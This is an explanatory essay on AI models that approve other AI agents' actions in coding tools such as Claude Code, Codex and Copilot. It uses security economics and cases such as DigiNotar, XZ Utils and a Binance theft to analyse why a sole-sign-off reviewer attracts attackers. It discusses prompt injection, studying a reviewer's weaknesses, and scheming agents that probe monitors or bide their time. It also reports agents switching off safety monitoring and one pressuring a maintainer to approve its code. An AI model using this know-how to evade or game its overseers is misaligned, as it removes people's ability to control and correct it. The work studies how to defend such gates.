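# Why the approval gate attracts attackers in layered AI oversight

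## How AI models came to approve the actions of other AI models

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files, opening web pages and calling other software. Some of these actions can delete data or leak secrets, so developers make the agent stop and ask before taking them. An approval gate is the point where a proposed action waits for a reviewer to allow or refuse it. In early coding agents, the reviewer was the user. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub each released a version of their coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Copilot) in which a second AI model can review actions instead, and Anthropic made this the default.

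A reviewing model decides whether another model's action may run. It is usually one part of layered oversight, which also limits what the agent can reach, monitors it while it works, and audits it afterwards. Approval differs from the other layers because granting it causes an action to run. When one reviewer can approve an action alone (sole sign-off), that reviewer is an obvious target for anyone who wants the action to run. Security engineers considered whether this makes the reviewer the most valuable target in the system, and what to do about it, long before language models existed, but their answers only partly fit the new systems.

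### One request, from proposal to execution

Anthropic keeps an internal log of things its agents did wrong, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) includes a typical entry. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on a shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

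Auto mode is the Claude Code setting in which a model approves actions. When it is on, Claude Code puts that command through a fixed sequence of checks, which Anthropic's documentation describes in *Choose a permission mode*. It first applies rules written by the user or the employer, which can allow an action, forbid it or send it to a person. If no rule matches, it allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. A deletion on a shared server is neither, so it goes to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

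The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands (except simple look-ups) and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not read the agent's prose or the contents of files and web pages the agent has opened. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the contents because outsiders can plant instructions in them. In the design of March 2026, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. It reviews the same material a second time, reasoning in writing, only if the first pass flags the action. The second pass clears most of the false alarms.

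Anthropic says the classifier should block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent then receives the refusal, some indication of the reason, and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. If no verdict arrives, for example because the connection broke, Claude Code refuses the action. If the classifier had allowed the deletion, the command would have run immediately without anyone else's approval.

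A reviewer at such a gate can allow a harmful action, which is a false approval, or block a legitimate one, which is a false refusal. (Anthropic calls these false negatives and false positives, respectively, because its classifier is built to detect danger.) After a false refusal, the agent usually finds another way with one retry, whereas a false approval can cause lasting damage, such as deleted branches. A stricter reviewer makes fewer false approvals but more false refusals, so every deployed system has settled on some tradeoff between the two.

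### Warning, stopping and releasing

Engineers tend to call everything around an agent a guardrail, which hides how much the powers of these checks differ.

Some checks only warn or advise. In Claude Code, a separate probe scans the material that comes back from files and web pages. When it finds text that resembles planted instructions, it adds a caution for the agent, which still receives the material. The UK Ministry of Justice's *copilot code review* guide describes Copilot's comments on code as advisory and the ordinary approval process as unchanged.

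Other checks can veto an action but cannot approve one. Claude Code's deny rules, for example, block actions in every mode, including the one that turns off nearly all other checks, and they cannot be configured to approve an action.

Other checks can approve actions. The classifier in auto mode can both approve and refuse, while assisted permissions, a feature that GitHub (2026) made generally available in October, can approve but not refuse. When Copilot requests to run a command, access a file path or open a web address, a language model evaluates the request. Clearly safe requests go ahead, and all others go to the user. If the model is too strict, the worst result is an annoyed user, but actions it wrongly approves take effect with no person watching.

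An administrator can turn an AI model's advice into a formal approval by changing a setting, without changing the model itself. Every Copilot review of a proposed code change now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. By default, this assessment is only advice. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* introduced an option that lets Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number the project requires.

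### The reference monitor

The classic standard for a gate comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported a panel's findings for the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Until then the military had mostly avoided the problem by giving everybody on a machine the highest clearance and building a barrier around the whole group. Sharing across clearances put a possibly hostile user, who could write programs, inside the barrier. That threat and the concentration of data and control in one place made computers what Anderson called "a uniquely attractive target". Commercial designers had assumed that violations were accidents, and had built their controls to contain errors.

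This work produced a remedy called the reference monitor, the mechanism in an operating system that enforces the rules on who may do what to which file or device. The system must consult it on every attempt at access, and it must be tamper-proof and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A language model does badly against this list, though not equally badly on each count.

The code around the reviewer model determines whether the system always consults it. In Claude Code, that code sends every command of a given class to the reviewer and refuses the command if no verdict comes back. But the class is deliberately narrow. Most edits in the project folder skip review, and the user's own rules and some installed add-ons can allow actions before they reach the reviewer. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, evaluates only requests to leave the sandbox, the walled-off environment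 in which Codex normally works. At most, the combination of sandbox, rules and model is always consulted in these products.

AI reviewers only partly meet the requirement to resist tampering. An agent on a laptop cannot rewrite a model that runs on the vendor's servers. But the model bases its decision on text, some of which comes from the agent under review, whereas a traditional monitor looks up an identity in a table that the wording of a request cannot change. Anthropic withholds much of the agent's text from its reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and the output of its tools, but not its hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. This gives the reviewer more evidence but also more exposure to manipulation. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that red-teaming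 (attacks by friendly testers) found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands.

A large language model cannot meet the third requirement because nobody can examine it completely. Confidence in one therefore rests on tests, which Anderson distrusted. The Air Force's "tiger teams" tried to break into systems and, as of 1972, had always succeeded. Anderson argued that even if a team failed, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. The same reasoning applies to a reviewing model that has withstood a round of red-teaming. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they do not expect this class of system to offer deterministic guarantees.

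The tradeoff is that reference monitors lack expressivity. A reference monitor can determine whether a given program may delete a given branch, but not whether "clean up old branches" was meant to cover the shared server. People had been answering questions of that sort at the approval prompt.

### Why people stopped answering

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes the high acceptance rate largely to approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes without reading.

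A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention on its own, because most prompts concern harmless commands and an attentive person would approve most of them too. OpenAI's reviewing model approves about 99% of what it reviews, and OpenAI presents that as a success. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they can evidently say no, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

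Many users avoided the permission prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic regards as practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same pattern among users of Codex inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with the word "python". They also found a configuration file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with the restrictions off. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to a reviewing model was no reviewer. In Anthropic's own comparison, the classifier also caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

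In code review, the problem was volume. Programmers normally submit a change as a pull request, which must be approved before it joins the main body of code. On the team that builds Claude Code, Claude writes most of the code, and human approval had become the slow step. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026), writing with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, says the team aims to reduce human review time as far as it can without raising reverts or incidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team later reverted fell by over 40%. Reverts are a reasonable measure of ordinary bugs, but they would not pick up a malicious change that nobody had noticed.

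### What was running by December 2026

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it was extending auto mode to most Claude apps on those plans. By late November it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and cloud provider, with exceptions such as organisations under Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Scripted runs, which have no user present, start in manual mode, where Claude Code denies any call that needs approval and has not received it another way. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

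OpenAI released Auto-review in April. OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox stays the same and only the party answering approval requests changes. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

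Codex users who disagree with a denial can approve the exact denied action for one retry, but the retry goes back through Auto-review. The reviewing model takes the user's approval into account, but may still overrule the user if the policy doesn't let users authorize that class of action.

Since September, GitHub has let Copilot's approval count towards a required approval, in a public preview that is off by default. Administrators can enable it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository (a project's store of code), and limit it to certain file paths. If the author pushes new commits after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a human reviewer's would. A November update, described in GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), gave mid-level reviews three reviewer models and another to combine their findings, but announced no change to the default. Many projects could start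 using Copilot's approvals by changing one setting, since more than 12,000 organisations run its review automatically on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

On 23 November, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a beta product in which Claude reviews a pull request, repairs it and approves it if the team's policy allows. The policy, a file in the repository, might require two people for billing code and one for test data. According to *Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for the approval feature, GitHub may accept Claude's approval as the single approval that a branch requires. A rule that lets Claude approve does not by itself start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed. If the number of required people is set to zero, a change written by a bot can merge without any person looking at it.

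Auto mode blocks Claude by default from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. The two products are consistent if the authority to approve is seen as coming from the policy file, which the team adopted in advance, rather than from an agent's decision on the spot. But that makes the file part of the approval gate. Once a repository meets the prerequisites, anyone who can merge a policy file into its main branch can turn on Claude Approvals, unless an owner of the organisation has turned the feature off.

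### Four threats

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. Two are innocent. The agent may be overeager and do more than the user wanted, or it may make an honest mistake about what a command will affect. Anthropic tuned its classifier to these two because it had real examples of them from internal testing. They probably cause most of the everyday damage, but they have little to do with why the approval gate becomes a target, since neither involves anyone looking for the weakest reviewer. Four other threats involve someone or something that might look for it.

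An outside attacker is a person or group with no legitimate part in the task who attacks the gate directly, for instance by taking over an account that can approve actions. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Both Anthropic and OpenAI designed and tested their reviewers with this threat in mind.

A scheming agent pursues its own aims and hides them from its overseers. Anthropic said in March that it did not see misaligned models of this kind in practice, and argued that blocking a dangerous action works whatever the motive behind it. That argument holds when the action looks dangerous, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming. A model hiding its intent could submit a request that looks benign, or do harm inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed. Hijacked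 and scheming agents both resemble Anderson's malicious user, who is already inside the barrier and can write programs.

The remaining threat is a corrupted reviewer, a reviewing model that no longer serves the people who installed it. Someone may have altered the model, its instructions or its policy file, or the model may have come to favour the agent it is meant to check. Anthropic's list omits this threat because it covers only what can go wrong with the agent. Anderson worried about the equivalent in Air Force computers. The Air Force hesitated to certify them partly because outside firms wrote the operating systems that enforced security, and might have left trapdoors in that software. Customers of today's coding agents depend on a supplier in much the same way. In both Claude Code and Codex, the default reviewer comes from the same company as the agent.

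## Why an attacker would choose the reviewer with sole sign-off

An attacker usually has several ways to get a harmful action to run, such as stealing a password, planting code in software the company installs, bribing an employee, or getting the reviewer to approve the action. To predict which one they will choose, we can estimate what each would gain them, how likely it is to work, and how much money and effort it would take.

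*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) presents a model of this kind for outsiders who break into computer systems for money. A target's attractiveness is the income a thief can expect from it, which rises with the value of the loot and the chance of getting it. Expected punishment counts against that income, as in the economist Gary Becker's earlier work on crime. The model's thieves are rational only in that they avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money.

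A reviewer with sole sign-off looks like a very good target. Its approval can release any action behind the gate, whereas a stolen password opens only what its owner could reach. Designers make the reviewer more valuable to attackers when they send it only the actions that could do real damage, as Anthropic does. The reviewer reads every request that comes to the gate, so an attacker can reach it without breaking in. The attacker also has only one set of weaknesses to learn.

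How much an attacker gains from fooling the reviewer depends on whether the trick works more than once. One mistake by the reviewer releases one action, which may be worth no more than a stolen password. But an attacker who finds a repeatable weakness can keep releasing actions until somebody notices.

### What layers add

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their mistakes are independent. If an action must pass all three, a harmful one gets through with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the last check can overrule the other two, the earlier checks may still raise alarms, but an attacker only needs to fool the last one, and the probability goes back up to 10%.

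Claude Code's classifier has a small version of this problem, because its second pass can clear whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both on 52 real dangerous actions attempted by overeager agents. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two passes together missed 17%, so the second pass wrongly cleared about one in nine of the actions that the first caught. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The second pass can only add misses, because it runs only on actions that the first pass flagged. Anthropic accepted this because the second pass cut false refusals from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions.

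In economics, Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) contrasted two rules for how separate efforts combine into shared protection. Everyone gets the level of protection that the smallest contributor provides under the weakest-link rule, and the level that the largest contributor provides under the best-shot rule. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city's defences. The city's safety depends on the lowest point if it has one wall of uneven height, but on the highest wall if it has several.

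Checks that an action must pass in turn are like several walls. When their mistakes are independent, they protect better than Varian's walls, because an attacker who gets past the best check may still fail at a worse one. When each reviewer can approve an action alone, security depends on the weakest reviewer. If any of ten managers can release a payment, the company is only as safe as its most careless manager. Varian shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody for whom being careful takes a lot of effort. If a single reviewer can overrule every earlier check, security depends on that reviewer alone, and the earlier checks add no protection.

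Hirshleifer and Varian both studied people who choose how much effort to make, and their results cast some doubt on the 0.1% figure. Hirshleifer found that the best-shot rule makes underinvestment worse. In Varian's two-person version, only the person with more to gain relative to cost makes any effort, and the other free-rides. The teams that build and pay for the checks might also free-ride, even though a language model does not slack off for this reason. A team that knows two more checks will follow has less reason to keep its own check's miss rate down to 10%.

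### Blocking work and releasing harm

An attacker who controls a reviewer with a veto can make it refuse good actions, which halts work, or let everything pass, which removes one layer but leaves the others to get past. With the three checks above, disabling one raises the chance of a harmful action getting through from 0.1% to 1%, while controlling a reviewer with sole sign-off raises it to 100%.

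A thief would much rather control the sign-off than block work, because a fraudulent payment may go unnoticed until someone examines the accounts. Blocked work is conspicuous because suppliers waiting for payment complain, and the company can bypass or replace the faulty check. Some attackers, though, would be satisfied with blocking work. Schechter and Smith point out that a competitor can profit from a company's losses, and that terrorists benefit from damage whether or not they take anything. An extortionist could demand money to let work resume. In a hospital or a power grid, blocking an urgent action could do as much harm as approving a bad one.

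Claude Code gives the same classifier different powers at different points. The classifier can stop an agent from handing part of its task to a second agent. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back, but at that point it can only attach a warning. An attacker who corrupted only this later check could hide a warning or raise a false one, but could not use the check to let a command run.

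### The fraudulent payment

As an example for comparing defences, suppose a company lets an AI agent request payments, and a reviewing model with sole sign-off releases or refuses them. An attacker wants the reviewer to release a fraudulent payment. The attacker can submit the request without preparation, or first spend resources learning the reviewer's weaknesses. A reviewer whose weaknesses the attacker has learned is a studied reviewer.

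| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Attacker's gain from the fraudulent payment | 100 |
| Cost of studying one reviewer | 10 |
| Chance that a studied reviewer approves the payment | 0.4 |
| Chance that an unstudied reviewer approves it | 0.05 |
| Cost to the attacker of a refusal | 0 |
| Good payments that each reviewer wrongly refuses | 1% |

An attacker who knows which reviewer will decide can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 if they study that reviewer before submitting the request, and 0.05 × 100 = 5 if they submit it without studying. They will therefore study the reviewer.

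Studying the reviewer raises the chance of success by 0.35, which is worth 35, so the attacker would spend up to 35 on it. Studying would no longer be worth its cost of 10 if the payment for success were less than about 29, or if the company hardened the reviewer until a studied attack succeeded less than 15% of the time. Even then, the attacker would send the request unprepared, because the attacker loses nothing if refused.

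Cutting the unstudied figure from 0.05 to 0.01 would hardly help the company, because the attacker would still study the reviewer and still expect 30. This matters when reading published test results, because they mostly resemble the unstudied figure. Anthropic's 5.7% miss rate on synthetic leaks is close to the example's 5%, and its 0.4% false refusal rate is somewhat below the example's 1%. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections and 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. The red-teamers who misled Auto-review came closer to studying it, but the published results don't include their success rate.

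The 0.4 is therefore an assumption, though indirect evidence suggests that studying a reviewer helps an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. It adds that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break such safeguards. In the example's terms, study still works but takes more effort, and a developer who raised its cost above 35 would make it unprofitable. Cat Wu of Anthropic said in July 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". This may be true of the attacks Anthropic had tried, but an attacker would study the reviewer to find one that Anthropic had not tried.

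The example also allows only one attempt. If the attacker could try ten times and each verdict were independent, a reviewer it had not studied would approve at least one request with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That equals its chance against a reviewer it had studied, without the effort of studying. Retries would help less in practice, because a model tends to give similar verdicts on similar requests, but they are still a good reason to limit how many refusals an agent can receive. Claude Code's limit is three refusals in a row, which gives the attacker a 14% chance by the same calculation. In scripted runs, reaching that limit ends the process. Auto-review also stops a run after repeated denials.

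### How a scheming agent differs

Through its ordinary work, a scheming agent could learn much of what an outsider would need extra effort to find out about the reviewer.

The agent makes many requests and can learn something from each verdict about what passes. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer. Denials are especially informative because they come with a reason. That reason would also help an agent looking for a harmful request the reviewer would accept, and OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer this way.

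An agent from the same model family as the reviewer may also be able to predict its verdict by considering how it would judge the request itself. When OpenAI and Anthropic described their systems in spring 2026, Auto-review ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Code's classifier ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Agents can study human reviewers too. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent researched a software project's maintainers and then unsuccessfully pressed one of them to approve its code.

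A scheming agent could make honest requests for weeks and save the harmful one for a day when it would look routine. Tests may underestimate this risk. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, objects that tests confined to one session miss awareness that builds up across sessions or in stored memory. It also says that oversight may weaken when people have to review large volumes of AI-written code.

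If study takes the agent no effort, its expected gain in the example rises from 30 to 40. The increase is modest, but the defence of making study harder, which can drive away an outsider, does nothing against an agent that gets the knowledge without effort.

A refusal may harm a scheming agent far more than an outsider. If the developer investigates and discovers the scheme, it can retrain or withdraw the model, ending all of the agent's plans. An agent that stood to lose 100 from a refusal would need a better than even chance of approval to try for a gain of 100. Such an agent would make few attempts and prepare them well, so a long record without attempts would be only weak evidence that it had no hidden aims.

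Schechter and Smith treat insiders separately from thieves because insiders have knowledge and access that make an attack easier, and because they typically commit one crime against one target. A scheming agent would have an insider's knowledge but could have many targets, since copies of the same model may be working at thousands of companies.

### When one model reviews for thousands of firms

Schechter and Smith's main point is that a thief pays only once to find a weakness in a product that many organisations use, and can then use it against every customer. A company that uses such a product as its reviewer is therefore not safe just because finding a weakness would cost more than a thief could steal from that company alone.

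Suppose the fraudulent payment in the example is worth only 10. An attacker who studied the reviewer to rob one firm would lose 6, since 0.4 × 10 − 10 = −6. But if 1,000 firms use the same reviewer and the same weakness works at all of them, attacking each firm once brings in 0.4 × 10 × 1,000 − 10 = 3,990. A shared reviewer can therefore make it profitable to attack firms that wouldn't be worth attacking individually.

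The reviewers in today's coding agents are products of this kind. Anthropic ships the core of its classifier's instructions as a fixed template that is the same for every customer, though customers can change what counts as trusted, what gets blocked and which exceptions apply. An attacker can subscribe to the product and study it privately. Schechter and Smith warned about this risk in packaged security tools generally, and recommended customised tools that attackers cannot obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the same concern about AI generally, because one fault in a widely used model can spread to every application built on it.

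How much the attacker gains from all these firms depends on how long the weakness lasts. For a thief who robs one victim after another, Schechter and Smith derive the total value of a weakness as

E = (s × L − c × F) / d

where s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L the loot, c the chance of conviction and F the fine. The last term, d, is the chance that one use of the weakness exposes it and leads to a repair. The top line is the expected profit from one theft. After each theft the thief can carry on with probability 1 − d, so the total is that profit multiplied by 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² and so on, a series that adds up to 1/d.

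With payments again worth 100 and no fines, each attempted theft from a studied reviewer brings in 40 on average. If d is 0.2, the weakness is worth 200 before subtracting the 10 spent on study. Doubling d to 0.4 halves that value to 100. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of victims, so it does not include the number of firms. When d is 0.2, the thief can expect about five attempts before a repair, whether the reviewer has a hundred customers or ten thousand.

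A shared reviewer has one advantage over the software that Schechter and Smith had in mind. Each copy of that software stayed vulnerable until the customer installed a patch, whereas a vendor that runs the reviewer on its own servers can repair it for everyone at once, provided somebody notices the false approvals.

It also doesn't help much if the thief attacks many firms at the same time, before any repair. Each additional firm then adds to the thief's risk of losing everything, which limits how many are worth attacking. Schechter and Smith's formula for equal targets implies that the thief should stop at about 50 firms if each adds one percentage point of risk, and at about 500 if each adds a tenth of a point. Identical defences reduce the added risk, because a method that went unnoticed at one firm will probably go unnoticed at the next. In 2003 automation had the drawback that a program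 had to recognise valuable data without human guidance. A hijacked AI agent that can read a company's files removes much of that difficulty.

In Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. Suppose a unit of effort costs either side 1, a working gate is worth 50 to the vendor, and breaking it would bring the attacker 10. The vendor's ratio is 0.02 and the attacker's is 0.1, so the attacker gives up. But if breaking the gate brings in 10 from each of ten firms, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.01, below the vendor's. To regain the advantage, the vendor would have to bear more of its customers' losses, through liability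 or lost business, or find a cheaper way to defend the gate.

### When the reviewer is not the best target

The reviewer is not a good target if the attacker has a cheaper way around it. In the example, a route that avoided the reviewer, cost nothing and worked 35% of the time would bring in 35, compared with 30 from studying the reviewer. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, assume that attackers always take the least costly route, and only when it is profitable. Their main case is British bank cards. When UK banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals kept cloning cards and used them to withdraw money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud without a physical card, such as in online purchases, rose much more than the banks had forecast.

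AI agents have equivalents of the foreign cash machine. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that gets around a rule requiring approval for external email by using an action the rule doesn't name to get the same result. Agents can also interfere with other layers. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that some switched off safety monitoring during routine tasks. Anthropic tries to close one such route by having auto mode suspend any user rule known to let the agent run arbitrary code, but it concedes that its list of those rules will always be incomplete.

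A company often cannot tell in advance which route is cheapest for an attacker. Böhme and Moore argue that it can then be rational to defend fewer points at first, see where attacks occur, and fix those points. In their simulation of 25 threats, a moderately uncertain defender who could add protection later started with 9 defences, while one who had to decide everything at the start bought 12. The flexible defender suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% for the other, but earned a 53% return on security spending, compared with 31%. Each successful attack cost only 2.5% of the asset's value, so the defender could afford to learn from it. The result is a poor guide to protecting a gate in front of irreversible actions, where the first false approval may do far more damage.

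The reviewer is also a poor target when its approval gains an attacker little. If the company capped payments at 25, studying the reviewer would net 0.4 × 25 − 10 = 0, while an unprepared request would net 1.25, so the attacker would stop studying. But the cap works only if the attacker can't spread the cost of studying across many firms. If 1,000 firms used the same reviewer and the attacker made one attempt at each, studying would still be more profitable unless the cap was below about 0.03.

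Penalizing the attacker for each refusal also changes the calculation. An unprepared request becomes unprofitable once the penalty exceeds about 5.3, but an attacker who studies the reviewer still profits until it reaches 50. Moderate penalties therefore deter only careless attackers. With a penalty of 10, for instance, the studied attack still has an expected gain of 24.

It is also hard to penalize the right party. Schechter and Smith note that a thief in another country may face no punishment at all. When a hijacked agent reaches its limit of refusals, the company loses a work session, while the person who planted the instructions loses very little. Most refusals would also be of innocent requests. If 10 of 10,000 payment requests were fraudulent and unprepared, the reviewer would refuse about 100 good payments and 9 or 10 bad ones, so the company would have to investigate each refusal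 before punishing anyone.

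## Cases in which the approver was the target

The fraudulent payment is an invented example, and real attackers may choose differently. But in four documented incidents between 2011 and October 2026, attackers tried to gain someone else's power to approve. One of the attackers was an AI agent. None of the approvers was a language model, so the cases are better evidence about the general claim on sole sign-off than about today's reviewing models.

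### A certificate authority

When a browser connects to a bank or an email service, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that confirms its identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Browser makers keep a list of authorities they trust, and in 2011 nearly any authority on the list could issue a certificate for any site. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, counted about 650 organisations with that power. Each could approve a certificate alone, so the security of the web depended on the least careful of them.

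In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One was for Google, and it let somebody pose as Gmail to users in Iran and read their mail. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the false Google certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran. Google had not asked DigiNotar for a certificate, and Google's own security made no difference, because the attacker got the certificate by breaking into DigiNotar, which was much easier.

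Whoever attacked DigiNotar had probably tried elsewhere first. A few months earlier, somebody had obtained nine false certificates through a partner of Comodo, a larger authority, and Fox-IT found a phrase from that attack in a file left behind at DigiNotar. Fox-IT also found outdated software and a weak password at DigiNotar. This fits Varian's weakest-link rule, although the evidence comes from only one attacker or group.

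DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July, revoked the false certificates it could find, and told no one outside the company. It missed a certificate for Google, which kept working until late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome. Chrome had a short built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. This check could only reject certificates, and it caught a false approval that every other browser accepted.

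Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and the company went bankrupt in September. Withdrawing that trust was awkward because the Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for public services. At the government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week to keep those services working. An approver that many people depend on is hard to switch off quickly, even when everybody knows that an attacker has been using it.

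### A volunteer maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, decided what went into it. Anyone who could get code past him might get it running on a large share of the world's servers.

The programmer Russ Cox later pieced together a timeline from public records. In October 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan sent its first contribution. In the spring of 2022 other accounts, which many investigators believe belonged to the same operation, began complaining that the project moved too slowly and needed another maintainer. By the end of that year Tan could add code directly, and in March 2023 published a release. The version Tan released in February 2024 contained a backdoor into computers that used it.

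The attacker spent 28 months acquiring Collin's power to approve code, rather than sending him the harmful code in 2021 and hoping he would miss it. Most of Tan's work in that time was useful, so a reviewer who judged each contribution on its merits would have been right to accept nearly all of it. A scheming AI agent would pose the same difficulty if it behaved well until a harmful request would look routine. This would take the agent less extra effort, because it does good work anyway, whereas Tan's good work took somebody years.

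The attack failed because Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it while looking into why logins on a test machine took half a second too long. He published the discovery on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. The harmful version had reached test editions of several Linux distributions but not the stable editions that most servers run.

Control of XZ Utils was therefore not quite enough. The people who assemble each distribution decide when to adopt a new version, and they usually put it in a test edition first. In Cox's timeline, Tan and another suspicious account spent the last days before the discovery seeking this second approval, asking Debian and Ubuntu, two of the largest distributions, to take the new version. The wait gave Freund time to find the problem, but the distributions' own packagers had missed it, and the next attack may not cause a half-second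 delay for someone to notice.

### The Binance theft

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, keeps some of its funds in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. Every transfer out of a wallet needs a digital signature made with that wallet's secret key. The analyst Harry Donnelly explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026) that exchanges let their systems sign such payments with no person involved. One Binance wallet had sent 18.9 million of them.

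On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from these wallets, roughly four times the amount stolen from Bybit in 2025. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

Donnelly wrote the next day that Binance's own systems had signed every transaction. In its *Security Incident Update*, published the same day, Binance said that its initial investigation pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, through which an attacker had gained access to a program on its servers and submitted unauthorised withdrawals. It had found no evidence that any wallet key had leaked. These statements support Donnelly's account without stating it, because a blockchain rejects a transfer that lacks a valid signature. If the thieves did not have the keys, some Binance system that did must have signed. Binance published a fuller report on 3 November, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance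 says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that the attackers had run a malicious script against the exchange's wallet-signing service. Donnelly's claim looks sound so long as Binance is right about the keys.

The thieves had prepared for five months. In June they got into the computer of an engineer on the wallet team. Binance noticed, replaced the machine and reset the engineer's credentials. But Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports that the intruders had already learned what the engineer and their colleagues did. They returned in September through a fake job interview with another engineer, and in late October they used stolen credentials to reach the signing service.

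The thieves did the kind of study described in the worked example, but they studied the people and computers around the approver. They apparently didn't need to learn how the approver made decisions, because it signed what reached it through the proper channel. A reviewing model examines the request, which should make it harder to use in this way. But ordinary code carries the request to the model and the verdict back, and a thief who controlled that code could ignore the verdict.

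Donnelly also found that one of the things Binance's systems signed gave the thieves lasting control of Binance's largest Ethereum wallet, rather than making a payment. The thieves then took about $2.5 billion from the wallet in a single transaction, without another signature from Binance. An approval that hands over authority can be worth far more to an attacker than approval of any one action. Approving a change to Claude Ship's policy file would hand over authority in this way.

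Most of the money left within about twenty minutes, so a repair could do little to limit the loss. By 3 November, according to Constantin, around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. Donnelly put the amount that nobody could freeze at $3.33 billion. For an attacker, that sum justifies five months of work even if most such campaigns fail. Binance said that it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during the year. Those may have been much less serious attempts, but if they were comparable, Binance suffered the largest theft on record despite stopping about 98% of the attacks.

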